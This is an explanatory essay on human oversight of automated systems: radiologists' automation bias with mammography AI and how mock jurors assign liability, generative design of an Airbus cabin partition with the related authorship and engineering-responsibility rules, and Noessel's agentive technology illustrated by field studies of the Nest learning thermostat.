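Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. In mammography, that evidence is the image on the radiologist's screen. Lång and colleagues thought the software had not introduced a harmful bias of this kind, because false alarms had not increased. But false alarms reflect only wrongly trusted high scores, which lead radiologists to recall healthy women. A radiologist who wrongly trusts a low score misses a cancer that may not surface for a year. The later figures for interval cancers are mildly reassuring about low scores, though only on average.

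In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. They made up the advice so that they would know which suggestions were wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a breast image is. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

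| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the software's suggestion was correct. A hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists would catch a mistake. Experience clearly helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, chose the wrong category more than half the time.

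The drop probably overstates the danger in a clinic. No patient's health depended on the answers, and some wrong categories, such as "benign" instead of "negative", would change nothing for the woman. The published comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how these radiologists would have done without any. The sample also included only five experts.

In other experiments, the effect of incorrect advice is more consistent for beginners than for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) in brain scans. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the software, but only 7 when it falsely reported an aneurysm in them. The very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. However, the review *Responsible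 Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

A radiologist can also rely on the software without changing the category she assigns. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists revised their assessments after seeing the software's output. They sometimes changed a category because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, as it is meant to do. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the software more than their own first judgment.

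These findings are consistent with MASAI. If the advice is usually good, radiologists who defer to it will do better on average, even though they do worse whenever it is wrong. But a radiologist's signature is supposed to be a safeguard when the software fails, and in Dratsch's experiment that was when radiologists' judgment was least reliable.

In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests that software could show a confidence level for each result and that hospitals could teach radiologists how it reaches its conclusions. He also thinks people defer to software less when they feel accountable for their own decisions. Courts can make a radiologist feel accountable, but they may push her towards the software's answer.

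### The jury and the ignored flag

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 ordinary people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, an experiment that Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. In one case a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient later died. The researchers varied what the participants learned about the use of AI. For the brain bleed, the shares who sided with the patient's side were as follows:

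| What the participants read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but it is partly reasonable to judge her more harshly when the software had found the bleed. Someone who overrules a warning had a better chance of preventing the harm than someone who never got one. How much more harshly she should be judged depends on how often such warnings are false, which jurors have little basis for estimating. They hear about the one warning that turned out to be right, because patients don't sue over a false alarm that their doctor correctly dismissed.

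In the first analysis of MASAI, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists found cancer in 136 of these women and dismissed 301 of the flags. A radiologist who worried mainly about being sued could have recalled all 301 women, but this would have raised total recalls by about a third, and most of the additional women would probably have been healthy.

Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as magic and that telling them about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, which may weaken or strengthen the effect.

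How a radiologist works with the software also matters to jurors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later experiment by the same team with 282 participants, again described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that she had breached a duty if she had read the scan once, but only 53 per cent did if she had read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

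American malpractice law generally compares a doctor with a reasonably careful colleague. As more radiologists use such software and follow it, a colleague who overrules it may start to look careless, even if the software has not become more accurate. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that in the American experiments lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations, although doctors sometimes expect that following a machine will get them into trouble. Following the advice doesn't guarantee safety, since half of the mock jurors still sided against the radiologist when she and the software had both missed the bleed. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this a "no-win" position for doctors, who are fully accountable for the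 outcome but have to rely on tools whose workings they can't see.

Radiologists face less legal pressure in some countries. Swedish patients can get compensation for avoidable injuries through patient insurance without proving negligence. A radiologist in the MASAI trial therefore had less reason to fear a jury than an American radiologist would, though she could still be to blame for a careless reading.

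### Whether doctors lose the skill

A radiologist can overrule bad advice only if she can still read the image herself. Pilots similarly need to keep their ability to fly by hand. The most direct medical evidence on whether such skills fade comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps.

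Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. The doctors, who were experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the months before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the months after. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier.

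MASAI's outcomes don't include how well radiologists read without help, but its control group gives a rough indication, because the same radiologists read images for both groups. The screening programme found about 5 cancers per thousand women before the trial, and the radiologists found 5.0 per thousand when working without the software during the trial. That doesn't look like a rapid loss of skill, but the margin of error, 4.4 to 5.6, is wide enough that there could have been a modest decline, and the trial enrolled women for only 20 months.

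Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got better at working with the software, since the advantage in detection grew from 20 per cent in the first analysis to 29 per cent in the whole trial. They mention growing trust as a possible reason, which would be welcome as long as the software was reliable enough to justify it. Lång and colleagues had warned that good results could lead to over-reliance later.

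Trainees may be more at risk than these radiologists, who had learned to read mammograms before the software arrived. The inexperienced readers in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions most often. A trainee who always works with a score on the screen also gets less practice at disagreeing with it. There is little evidence yet about what happens to such trainees after ten years.

### A missed cancer with a score of 6

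Suppose the software gives a woman's examination a score of 6, one radiologist reads it and clears her, and she finds a lump 14 months later. A specialist who then reviews the original image can see the tumour.

The screening programme set the aim of finding cancers early without alarming too many healthy women. The choice of method was shared. The radiologist decided how to examine the image, but the programme had decided that a score of 6 needs only one reader, and the software had given the image that score. The radiologist then read the image and signed the reading.

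The woman noticed the problem herself, but only the radiologist could have caught it in time. Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 examinations an hour, which gave the radiologist a little over a minute. If the software had given the examination a score of 10, a second radiologist would have read it too.

Who compensates the patient for a missed tumour depends on the country. An American court might hold the radiologist or her employer liable, while in Sweden the patient insurance might pay. Blame is harder to assign. The radiologist should perhaps have seen the tumour, but she didn't choose to be the only reader, and the software's low score indicated that cancer was very unlikely. The screening programme can use the trial results to defend single reading, provided that the software keeps performing as it did in the trial.

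Lång and colleagues say that any hospital using such software needs a system to monitor it. An individual radiologist could hardly tell from her own cases that the low scores had become less reliable. If she read 5,000 examinations a year with scores of 1 to 7, she could expect to find about one cancer among them.

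## Design software that proposes solutions to a designer

In generative design, a person describes a problem, and a program searches for shapes that fit the description. A design problem has no single right answer, whereas a biopsy can often settle whether a radiologist read a mammogram correctly. Many different walls could separate an airliner's seats from its galley and survive a crash, and somebody has to choose between them. Like the radiologist, the designer makes the final decision, but she has also decided beforehand what the program looks for.

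### From the pencil to the agent

An engineer who draws such a wall with a pencil and ruler decides where every line goes. She may calculate that a strut is too thin, but she has to think of a better place for it herself.

Computer drafting took over much of the redrawing. Ivan Sutherland's 1963 program Sketchpad let a user draw two lines with a light pen and tell the computer to make them parallel. In a modern drafting program, the engineer can specify that a strut ends at a certain bracket, and the strut follows when she moves the bracket. She still chooses all the parts and how they relate, and the program calculates their positions.

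With generative design, the program draws the struts from the engineer's inputs. *Generative Design for Performance Enhancement, Weight Reduction, and its Industrial Implications* (2020) lists these inputs as the geometry to preserve, the obstacles to avoid, the objective (usually the lowest mass), the loads, the materials and the manufacturing method. The engineer then chooses among the program's proposals, changes one or rejects them all. This is roughly step 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same as the three suggested replies to the joiner's email, except that the program may discard thousands of candidates before the engineer sees any.

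A software agent could also run parts of the project beyond the drawing itself. It might collect the requirements, start the search, compare the results and order a prototype. The engineer's remaining decisions would depend on when the agent has to stop and ask her. If it settles the requirements by itself and asks her only to pick the final shape, she has given up more control than she might realize.

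### The wall between the seats and the galley

The best-documented example is a partition for the Airbus A320, which Airbus developed with The Living, a design studio owned by the software company Autodesk. The partition supports a fold-down seat for two flight attendants and must transfer the seat's load to the aircraft. It also needs a large removable panel so that a stretcher can be carried round the corner, and the opening for this panel interrupts the path of the load. *Nature-Based Hybrid Computational Geometry System for Optimizing Component Structure* (Nagy, Zhao and Benjamin, 2018) explains how the team set up the problem, and Autodesk's *Reimagining the future of air travel* gives two of the limits on the design.

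| What people specified | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight | Half that of the existing partition |
| Load | The seat and two attendants at 16 times the force of gravity |
| Attachment to the aircraft | Four points |
| Thickness | At most an inch |
| Movement under load | Less than 2 millimetres |
| Stress in any strut | Less than half of what the material allows |
| Large holes | As few as possible |

The team also decided what kind of design the program could produce. They marked 48 points on the panel: the 4 where it attaches to the aircraft, the 16 where the seat attaches to it, and 28 more along the edge. Each strut had to run in a straight line between two of these points and stay inside the panel.

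The program gives each point a weight between 0 and 1. It draws a strut from the point with the highest weight to that point's highest-weighted neighbour, then lowers both weights so that later struts are more likely to start elsewhere. After drawing a set number of struts, it connects any seat points that are still loose. The team took the idea from slime mould, which spreads out a dense network and then keeps the links that connect its food most efficiently. Fifty numbers determine each design: the 48 weights, the number of struts and the rate at which the weights fall.

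A genetic algorithm then searched for good sets of numbers. It combined the numbers of the better designs, changed some at random and tested the results in a simulation of the forces. It tried about 20,000 designs, 200 in each of 100 generations.

This search could not try every possible design, although Autodesk describes generative design as exploring "all of the possible permutations" to find the best option. The weights can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are far too many combinations to try, and the program never considered a curved strut. There was also no single best option, because closing large holes takes more metal. The search produced a range of designs in which the lighter a design was, the more large holes it had. Nagy and colleagues chose the one that only just met the weight target and had the fewest large holes. An airline that cared more about fuel might have picked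 a lighter one from the same range.

People continued to work on the design after this choice. They replaced each strut with a fine lattice and had the thickness of its beams adjusted to the local stress. They then divided the partition into more than 100 pieces, each small enough to fit into a metal printer. The designers reported that the finished partition weighed half as much as the old one, but Airbus (2016) put the saving at 45 per cent, or 30 kilograms. Autodesk estimated that each partition would save an airline 3,180 kilograms of fuel a year.

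### Why the constraints are part of the design

The team added the goal about large holes because passengers or objects might bump into the wall. Structural calculations would not have supplied this goal, and without it the program would have treated a large hole only as a way to save weight. Somebody thought of the passengers in time, but a program can't detect that a requirement is missing if it has no information about what the wall is for.

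The limits also reflect decisions about risk. Keeping stress below half of what the metal allows is a standard safety margin. A smaller margin would permit a lighter wall, which would save the airline fuel but put the flight attendants on the folding seat at greater risk. A designer may change the wall more by raising the stress limit from 50 to 60 per cent than by spending a week comparing candidates.

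Airbus later used generative design for the layout of an engine factory, with ten criteria of unequal weight. According to an undated announcement by Autodesk, these included construction cost, daylight, the flow of engines between stations and the distance from workstations to toilets. Somebody had to decide how much money a shorter walk to the toilet was worth, and employees might have answered differently from the finance department. The software produced two main options, a larger building with an unusual outline and a smaller rectangular one. Bastian Schaefer, who led the project at Airbus, said that the process helped the team overcome "preconceived notions and blind spots". It probably did, since few architects would have drawn the first building unprompted. But a program can only help with blind spots about the solution, and cannot detect that the criteria omit something important,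 such as the effect on neighbours.

The partition's history shows how much can depend on a decision made before the search. The team wanted to use metal printing from the start. Nagy writes in *Bionic Partition* that they needed three years to produce a testable prototype. Autodesk hoped to see the partition in aircraft by 2018. It passed a first phase of tests, and Autodesk promised further tests and a test flight in another announcement. The designers' 2018 paper still described it as undergoing testing and certification.

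Airbus then gave up printing the wall. According to the undated announcement, the reasons were conditions in the manufacturing market and requirements for materials. Airbus planned instead to print only a mould and cast the part in a metal already certified for flight, as Autodesk's *The Airbus Generative Design Journey* (2020) confirms. Autodesk says the second version is as light and strong as the first, and cheaper to make. The first search couldn't have shown that printing was the wrong choice, because it looked only for a light wall that a printer could make.

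The "Bionic Partition" that airlines have been flying with since 2021 is a different product, a carbon-fibre panel from the Swiss company Bucher, described in *Airbus installs innovative Bionic Partitions in A320s* (Gavine, 2021). It passed its own 16g approval.

Lattices like the one in the Autodesk partition are hard for people to check. Architect Magazine's *The Living and Autodesk Apply Bionic Design to an Airbus 320 Partition* says the wall looks like "a nightmare of a truss structure to analyze and fabricate". Nagy and colleagues say that existing tools don't let a designer reason about shapes in such fine detail. A radiologist can at least look at the mammogram again, but an engineer who can't judge the lattice by eye has to run another simulation or break a real lattice. A crash test is a good check because it doesn't depend on the program that produced the design, although it covers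 only the kinds of crash that somebody thought to test.

### Ten designers and an imaginary agent

In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) asked ten people how they would want to work with an agent that does more than search for shapes. All ten worked in the UK. The study calls them professional designers, but seven had job titles such as design researcher or postdoc, and one managed communications projects.

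Each participant went through 21 cards that told a story about a team designing a hiking app. The team used a platform with an agent called Idy. Some cards asked what Idy could do about a problem, such as a designer who couldn't find a picture she had saved. On many of these, the participant answered first and then opened a flap, or clicked a button, to see and criticise the researchers' own suggestion. Having participants answer first was a sensible way to keep the suggestions from shaping those answers. The sessions averaged a little under an hour.

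The researchers sorted the answers into five roles for an agent:

- A work coordinator writes meeting summaries and task lists.
- A resource steward names, sorts and finds files.
- A guardian keeps track of what the designer has looked at and reminds her of the goal.
- A reframer offers counterexamples and other points of view.
- A creative catalyst produces rough ideas for a designer to develop.

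Participants mostly wanted to leave routine work to the agent and keep creative decisions for themselves. In one scene, a designer records an idea while cooking breakfast, and Idy turns the recording into images before the meeting. A participant the study calls Dylan disliked having Idy make the images, saying, "I would want to be in control". Another participant, Ben, wanted a person to always make the final decision. Julia would welcome unexpected suggestions while exploring ideas, but not when she was under pressure to carry out a plan. Most participants also wanted to limit what clients could do with the platform, for instance by letting them comment on a design but not change it.

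Even if the designer makes the final decision, a resource steward that shows her twelve pictures out of ten thousand will influence it, much as the joiner's mail filter influenced which customers got a reply. One participant, Aaron, suggested that an agent might deliberately misplace some pictures so that the designer would make connections she would otherwise miss. He also wanted it to help her sort the archive instead of doing it all for her, which would give her a better idea of what was in it.

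The researchers then propose a chart for dividing each task between designer and agent, with "responsibility" as one of its five dimensions. In their example of organising files, the agent has high responsibility and the designer moderate responsibility. These ratings make sense if responsibility means how much of the work the agent does. But the chart defines the highest level of responsibility as full accountability for decisions and results, which an agent can't have. If the agent puts one client's confidential sketches into another client's folder, it has caused the leak, but the design firm will have to explain it to both clients.

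The participants were also answering questions about an imaginary product. The researchers note that participants had little experience of agents, that volunteers may differ from other designers, and that evidence about agents in design work was scarce. The way firms use image generators, which are older than agents, doesn't quite match what the participants wanted. Zaha Hadid Architects use such programs to develop design ideas, and Audi built one to inspire new wheel rims. Most participants wanted people to lead this kind of creative work, though the programs may fit the role of catalyst if the architects treat the images only as starting points.

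Staying in charge of ideas may be harder than the participants expected. In an earlier experiment, Wadinambiarachchi and other colleagues gave people AI-generated images as inspiration for a quick design task. Seeing the images increased design fixation, the tendency to stick to ideas one has already seen, even though people could reject any of the images. An agent that offers a designer a starting point may therefore narrow the range of ideas she considers while leaving her free to choose others.

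### Authors and inventors

Under US copyright law, courts have to decide how much of a work a person must determine to count as its author. In the D.C. Circuit case *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture, listing his program, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. He wrote on the application that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. It pointed out that the Act describes authors as owning property, dying, leaving heirs and signing documents, and mentions machines only as tools. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, though Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a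 later case.

Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had made and directed the program, but he raised this too late for the court to consider, so the decision leaves that question open. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* says the decision will probably have little practical effect, since people can avoid the problem by naming the program's user as the author.

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published a report on how much a user has to contribute to AI output for copyright to protect it. Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) summarises the Office's conclusion that copyright protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. A person can do this by arranging or changing the output creatively, or by putting in work of their own that remains visible in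 the result. Prompts alone aren't enough with current technology. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's example, an image of a cat in a robe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, its pose, the clothes under the robe or the human hand that appeared in the picture.

Copyright generally doesn't cover the working shape of an aircraft part, so a company would seek a patent instead. In 2022, in another case brought by Thaler, a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor. New guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025 treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working solution and not just a general goal.

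By this standard, someone who only asked for a wall half as heavy as the old one would have stated a problem without inventing anything. The partition team has a better claim to having invented something, since they devised the rule for growing struts and added the lattice. It is harder to say whether any of them had the complete wall in mind before the program displayed it.

### Responsible charge

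Engineers face a stricter test than artists because a badly designed bridge can kill people. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to seal the plans for a building or bridge, and may do so only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. The state licensing boards' model law defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers adds that reviewing finished documents without having helped develop them does not qualify.

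So an engineer who only looked through an agent's completed plans before sealing them, the way the joiner approves a finished email, wouldn't have been in charge of the design. The rule is older than software agents, and its purpose was to stop engineers from selling their seal to people without a licence.

Generative design needn't break the rule. Engineers have long relied on programs for calculations they couldn't do by hand. An engineer who sets the loads and limits, understands the search method and tests the chosen design independently seems to be in charge, even if she never looked at the other 19,999 candidates. But if an agent also chose the loads, she would be reviewing its engineering decisions after the fact.

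Many states exempt engineers from this rule when they design products for their own employer, so it often doesn't apply to an aircraft manufacturer. Aviation authorities check the part itself instead. They can find out whether a wall fails at 16g without knowing who or what placed the struts, but they can't get an explanation of the placement from the manufacturer's program.

### Who answers for the partition

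Airbus set the goal of a lighter wall. The designers chose the search method and the final candidate, and the program decided where the struts went within the designers' limits. 3D printers made the pieces and people assembled them. Airbus found the trouble with printing while trying to turn a prototype into a product, when it still had time to change its plans. Designers usually have more time than the joiner to correct a problem, because years can pass between drawing a part and flying it with passengers.

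The change came before the wall went into production, so nobody had to answer for an injury. If a certified partition broke in a survivable crash and hurt the two attendants on the folding seat, the program's choice of struts might be one of the causes. The engineers had a duty to enter the right loads and test the result, and they would be to blame if they had ignored a bad test result. Depending on the country's product liability law, the manufacturer could be liable even if the engineers had all been careful, and it would be a weak defense to argue that no person had drawn the broken strut.

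## The learning thermostat and the idea of agentive technology

An engineer who uses generative design reviews the proposals before anyone builds one, but the owner of a learning thermostat rarely checks what it does. It may start the heating at 5:40 a.m. because she adjusted the dial last week, and if she is warm at breakfast, she never learns that the thermostat made a decision. Christopher Noessel's *Designing Agentive Technology* (2017) opens with the thermostat as an example of agentive software, the kind that answered the joiner's email unseen.

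### From a leaf to the Nest

Noessel's history begins with somebody waving a broad leaf to keep cool. A fire produces heat on its own, but a person still has to feed it and open or close the furnace door. With all such tools, someone has to notice that the room is too hot or too cold and then act.

Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch inventor born in 1572 who worked mostly in England, built what is now regarded as the first automatic temperature regulator. As the air in his furnace warmed, it pushed up a column of mercury, which closed a damper on the heat source. When the air cooled, the mercury sank and the damper opened again. Drebbel could set the temperature by adjusting the height of the mercury and then leave the furnace unattended.

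In 1885 Albert Butz patented a "damper flapper" that gave a fire more air as the room got cold. Mark Honeywell bought the patent, and twenty years later his company sold a thermostat with a thermometer on it, so people could set the temperature by a number instead of by feel. In the 1950s Henry Dreyfuss designed the Honeywell Round, which combined the thermometer and the control in one dial. Noessel says it hung in most homes for nearly three decades.

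The Nest thermostat came out in October 2011 and cost $249, when an ordinary programmable one cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call it the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It records each temperature change people make, and after about a week it turns these changes into a weekly schedule, which it keeps revising. If its motion sensor detects nobody for about two hours, it switches to Auto-Away, which lets the house get colder in winter or warmer in summer.

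The Nest can set the target temperature itself, which Drebbel's furnace could not. Noessel also considers the Nest the big leap, and the changes between the two incremental, but Drebbel's furnace already ran unattended, which is a large part of what Noessel means by agentive. Drebbel's regulator could miss the temperature he had chosen but couldn't change it, while a Nest can hold a house steady at a temperature that nobody in it wants.

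### The hammer and the valet

In *Fait Accompli*, a chapter of the book, Noessel defines agentive technology as software that monitors a stream of data for triggers and responds with narrow artificial intelligence, which handles one sort of task, to help its user reach a goal. The data may be as simple as the time of day. By this definition, an internet search is a tool, because the user asks and waits for the answer. If she saves the search and the program notifies her of a new result next month, the search becomes agentive.

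Noessel contrasts the hammer with the valet, his model of an agent. A good tool helps a person do a task well, while a good agent does the task for them according to their preferences. A hammer should fit the hand and give immediate feedback, whereas an agent should be easy to set up and have clear "touchpoints", the occasions when the user has to deal with it. Both can escape the user's notice when they work well. A carpenter knows at once when his hammer slips, but the user of an agent may discover a mistake only later, as when a man opens his suitcase and finds that his valet has packed the wrong shirts.

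Buying a ticket for a flight abroad illustrates the difference between an assistant and an agent. An assistant presents the options and their trade-offs, and may help the traveller avoid a journey with five layovers, but she chooses the flight. An agent monitors the airlines' offers and alerts her when one fits her preferences. It may also buy the ticket if she has authorised it to do so and its confidence is high enough.

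Those last two versions are both agentive, but they leave her with very different amounts of control, because the term only describes where the user's attention is. An alert, which is around step 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, does her no harm if it is wrong. A program that buys the ticket and tells her afterwards is at step 7, so she needs to have set a maximum price.

Noessel also separates agentive technology from automation, which he says aims to remove the human from the system. His *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an automatic pet feeder, which differs from automation because its owner has to refill it, clear food stuck in the rotors and sometimes pause the feeding schedule. This distinction is rather weak, because many factory machines also need someone to refill them and clear jams, and Drebbel's furnace served a human well by removing him from the work.

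Noessel seems to know that the definition is too broad. He imagines a philosopher objecting that even a light switch monitors the position of its lever and acts on someone's behalf. He replies that the concept is meant less as a test than as a productive way to think about design. That's fair, but the claim that an agentive product is "explicitly in service to a human" is more than a way of thinking, because one can ask which human it serves and whether it really does.

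### Designing for an owner who isn't looking

The designer of a hammer can assume that the carpenter is there, but a thermostat may run with nobody present, so its designer has to plan in advance when it will notify the owner and how the owner can respond. Much of the second part of Noessel's *Designing Agentive Technology* deals with these occasions, in chapters such as "Ramping Up with an Agent" and "Handling Exceptions". Andrew Clark's notes on the book place the stages in chapters 5 to 9.

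Before the device does anything, the owner has to learn what it can and can't do. Noessel advises against making an agent seem human, since its abilities are less than human, and he suggests showing people sample results. The box for a thermostat could show a schedule that the thermostat produced for a similar house. It should also include a note that the sensor detects only people who pass within its range, so that someone who works all day in the attic knows it may not detect them.

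Next the designer collects the owner's goals and permissions. Sensible defaults reduce the number of questions the owner has to answer, but a thermostat's two main goals, a comfortable house and a low bill, conflict. The designer must either ask the owner which matters more or decide for him. Permissions need as much care, because the motion sensor detects when the house is empty and a burglar could use that information. Somebody other than the owner may also want to change the temperature.

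A trial run comes before the launch if a mistake would be serious. Noessel says users can watch it sped up. A thermostat could simulate a January week in a minute and show when the boiler would start and roughly what the heating would cost. Most houses probably don't need this, because a chilly evening does little harm, but it would be worth doing in a house with a newborn baby.

Once the thermostat is running, the owner should be able to see what it is doing and what it will do next. It should also alert him to a worrying trend before it becomes an emergency. For example, if the living room takes twice as long to warm up as it did last month, the boiler may be failing. He also needs a pause control that shows clearly when the program is paused. Otherwise, someone who pauses the schedule for a party and forgets to restart it could heat an empty house while he is on holiday.

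Tuning is for recurring errors. A trigger can fire when it shouldn't, as when the thermostat turns the heating down because a woman reading on the sofa hasn't moved past the sensor for two hours. It can also fail to fire, as when a dog walking about keeps the heating on in an empty house. Noessel wants users to be able to skip a single case, keep a list of exceptions and write rules in a restricted form of plain language, with a preview of what each rule would do. "Turn down after two hours without movement, except on Sundays" might be enough for the woman on the sofa. Users should also be able to adjust what the thermostat does after a trigger, for instance to let the room cool by three degrees instead of six.

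People need to be able to take control from an automated system and to hand it back. Taking over from a thermostat is easy because anyone can turn the dial, and a house cools slowly enough that the owner usually has plenty of time, which a pilot or driver may not have. Handing control back is harder to design. An owner who sets 75°F at eight in the evening might want that temperature for an hour, until bedtime or every evening from then on. A thermostat that resumes its schedule without showing when it will do so overrides a decision the owner thought was his.

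Noessel also wants users to keep practising the task, so that they can still do it when the agent can't. He suggests regular takeover drills, and letting people do the task alongside the agent, using a copy of its data. A thermostat's owner would probably only need to run the heating by hand for a day each autumn.

Finally, the service has to end without trouble, even when its user has died. When a family sells its house, the thermostat stays on the wall. The buyers inherit a schedule learned from strangers, and the seller may still be able to turn off their heating from his phone. So the designer has to provide a way to remove the seller's access and delete what the program has recorded about him.

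### A daughter who doesn't like hot weather

Yang and Newman studied how people lived with the first version of the Nest. Between February and September 2012 they interviewed 23 people from 19 households in the United States, and ten of these people also kept a diary for three weeks. Most liked the device, largely because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. Nine participants said its learning feature remembered their settings well enough, while eight said the feature didn't work well.

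One man was happy with his Nest in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The Nest then scheduled the lower temperature for every day, and the man said, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

Turning the dial to 70°F is the same action whether a person means "for my daughter, this week" or "from now on". The program recorded the action but had no access to the reason for it. Yang and Newman point out that this version also did not use data on humidity, the weather outside or which members of the household were at home. But they argue that more sensors would not fully solve the problem, because some human behaviour is unpredictable and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

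They propose "exception flagging" instead. The thermostat would keep learning from ordinary changes, but people could mark a change as temporary, and the program would leave it out of the schedule. This would have solved the problem of the daughter's visit, and it fits Noessel's tuning stage. But Yang and Newman admit that a person who is simply too hot may not know whether the change is an exception. Asking him next week might irritate him more than the wrong temperature did.

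Auto-Away failed in a different way. A software developer was working at home when he noticed that the house had warmed to about 80°F (27°C) because the sensor hadn't detected him. He turned Auto-Away off, then walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours in case that wasn't enough. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house because Auto-Away was off, but he still didn't turn it back on.

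Another participant deleted temporary changes from his schedule. The learning then seemed to stop, and he assumed he had done something wrong. One father set his schedule by hand so that the Nest wouldn't learn from his family, who in his opinion set the temperature too high or too low. This suggests a problem with the words "your preferences" in Noessel's comparison, since most thermostats have several users. In 18 of the 19 households that Yang and Newman studied, a man was mainly in charge of the thermostat, and many of these men worked in software. A more typical sample might have found the learning harder to manage, or might have bothered with it less.

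The researchers went back a year later and interviewed 15 people from nine of the households, who had owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014, *Making Sustainability Sustainable*). At first, checking what the Nest was doing had become a new household chore, which some people had enjoyed. By the second study, many couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule.

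When the researchers asked them to look at their thermostats, people in four of the nine households were surprised by what they found. The developer who had walked past his thermostat each hour found that it let the house warm to 85°F on working days but only to 80°F in Away mode, so the air conditioner worked harder when he went away for the weekend than when he went to the office. One couple's Nest had no schedule. Another man hadn't checked his for about a year and trusted it "because it's a computerized thing, and it's fancy and it lights up".

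Noessel writes that an agent is out of sight when it is working. These thermostats were out of sight too, which is why the mistakes lasted. Nobody was uncomfortable, so nobody had a reason to look, and the owners learned about the waste only because a researcher asked. To avoid this, a designer has to interrupt people who are content, and a device that does so too often will annoy them.

### Whether the thermostats saved energy

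The people in the first study had mostly hoped to save energy, and many couldn't tell whether they had. *Nest Learning Thermostat Pilot Program Savings Assessment* (Kelsven, Weber and Urbatsch, 2016) estimates the savings from 176 free Nests that the Bonneville Power Administration and a local utility in Washington State installed in houses with heat pumps between 2013 and 2015. The estimated average saving ranged from 745 to 955 kilowatt-hours a year across three statistical models, roughly 4 per cent of a household's electricity.

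This evidence is weaker than it looks because the households volunteered and weren't assigned at random. The result also partly reflects choices the owners didn't make. The installers set each Nest to "max savings", which limits the use of the heat pump's expensive backup heater, and within two weeks a contractor logged in to each thermostat to check that the setting was still on. The participants' contract barred them from changing their password during those two weeks, and most never changed it afterwards.

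Most survey respondents were satisfied, but 12 per cent had wanted to adjust the settings and couldn't. A common reason was that Auto-Away came on while people were at home, as it had for the developer.

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analysed a randomised trial of 1,385 volunteer households in California. About half were offered a free smart thermostat, and the others kept their old one. Engineering models had predicted that the new thermostats would save 1.3 per cent of electricity and 4.0 per cent of gas. Over 18 months of data, electricity use fell by 0.09 per cent and gas use rose by 1.70 per cent, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

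Manual overrides may explain this result. In logs from 372 of the households, the schedules people had programmed were efficient on average, but people overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy. Households with efficient habits did save about as much as the engineers had predicted. The researchers warn that the habits may not have caused the savings, since people with such habits may differ from the rest in other ways.

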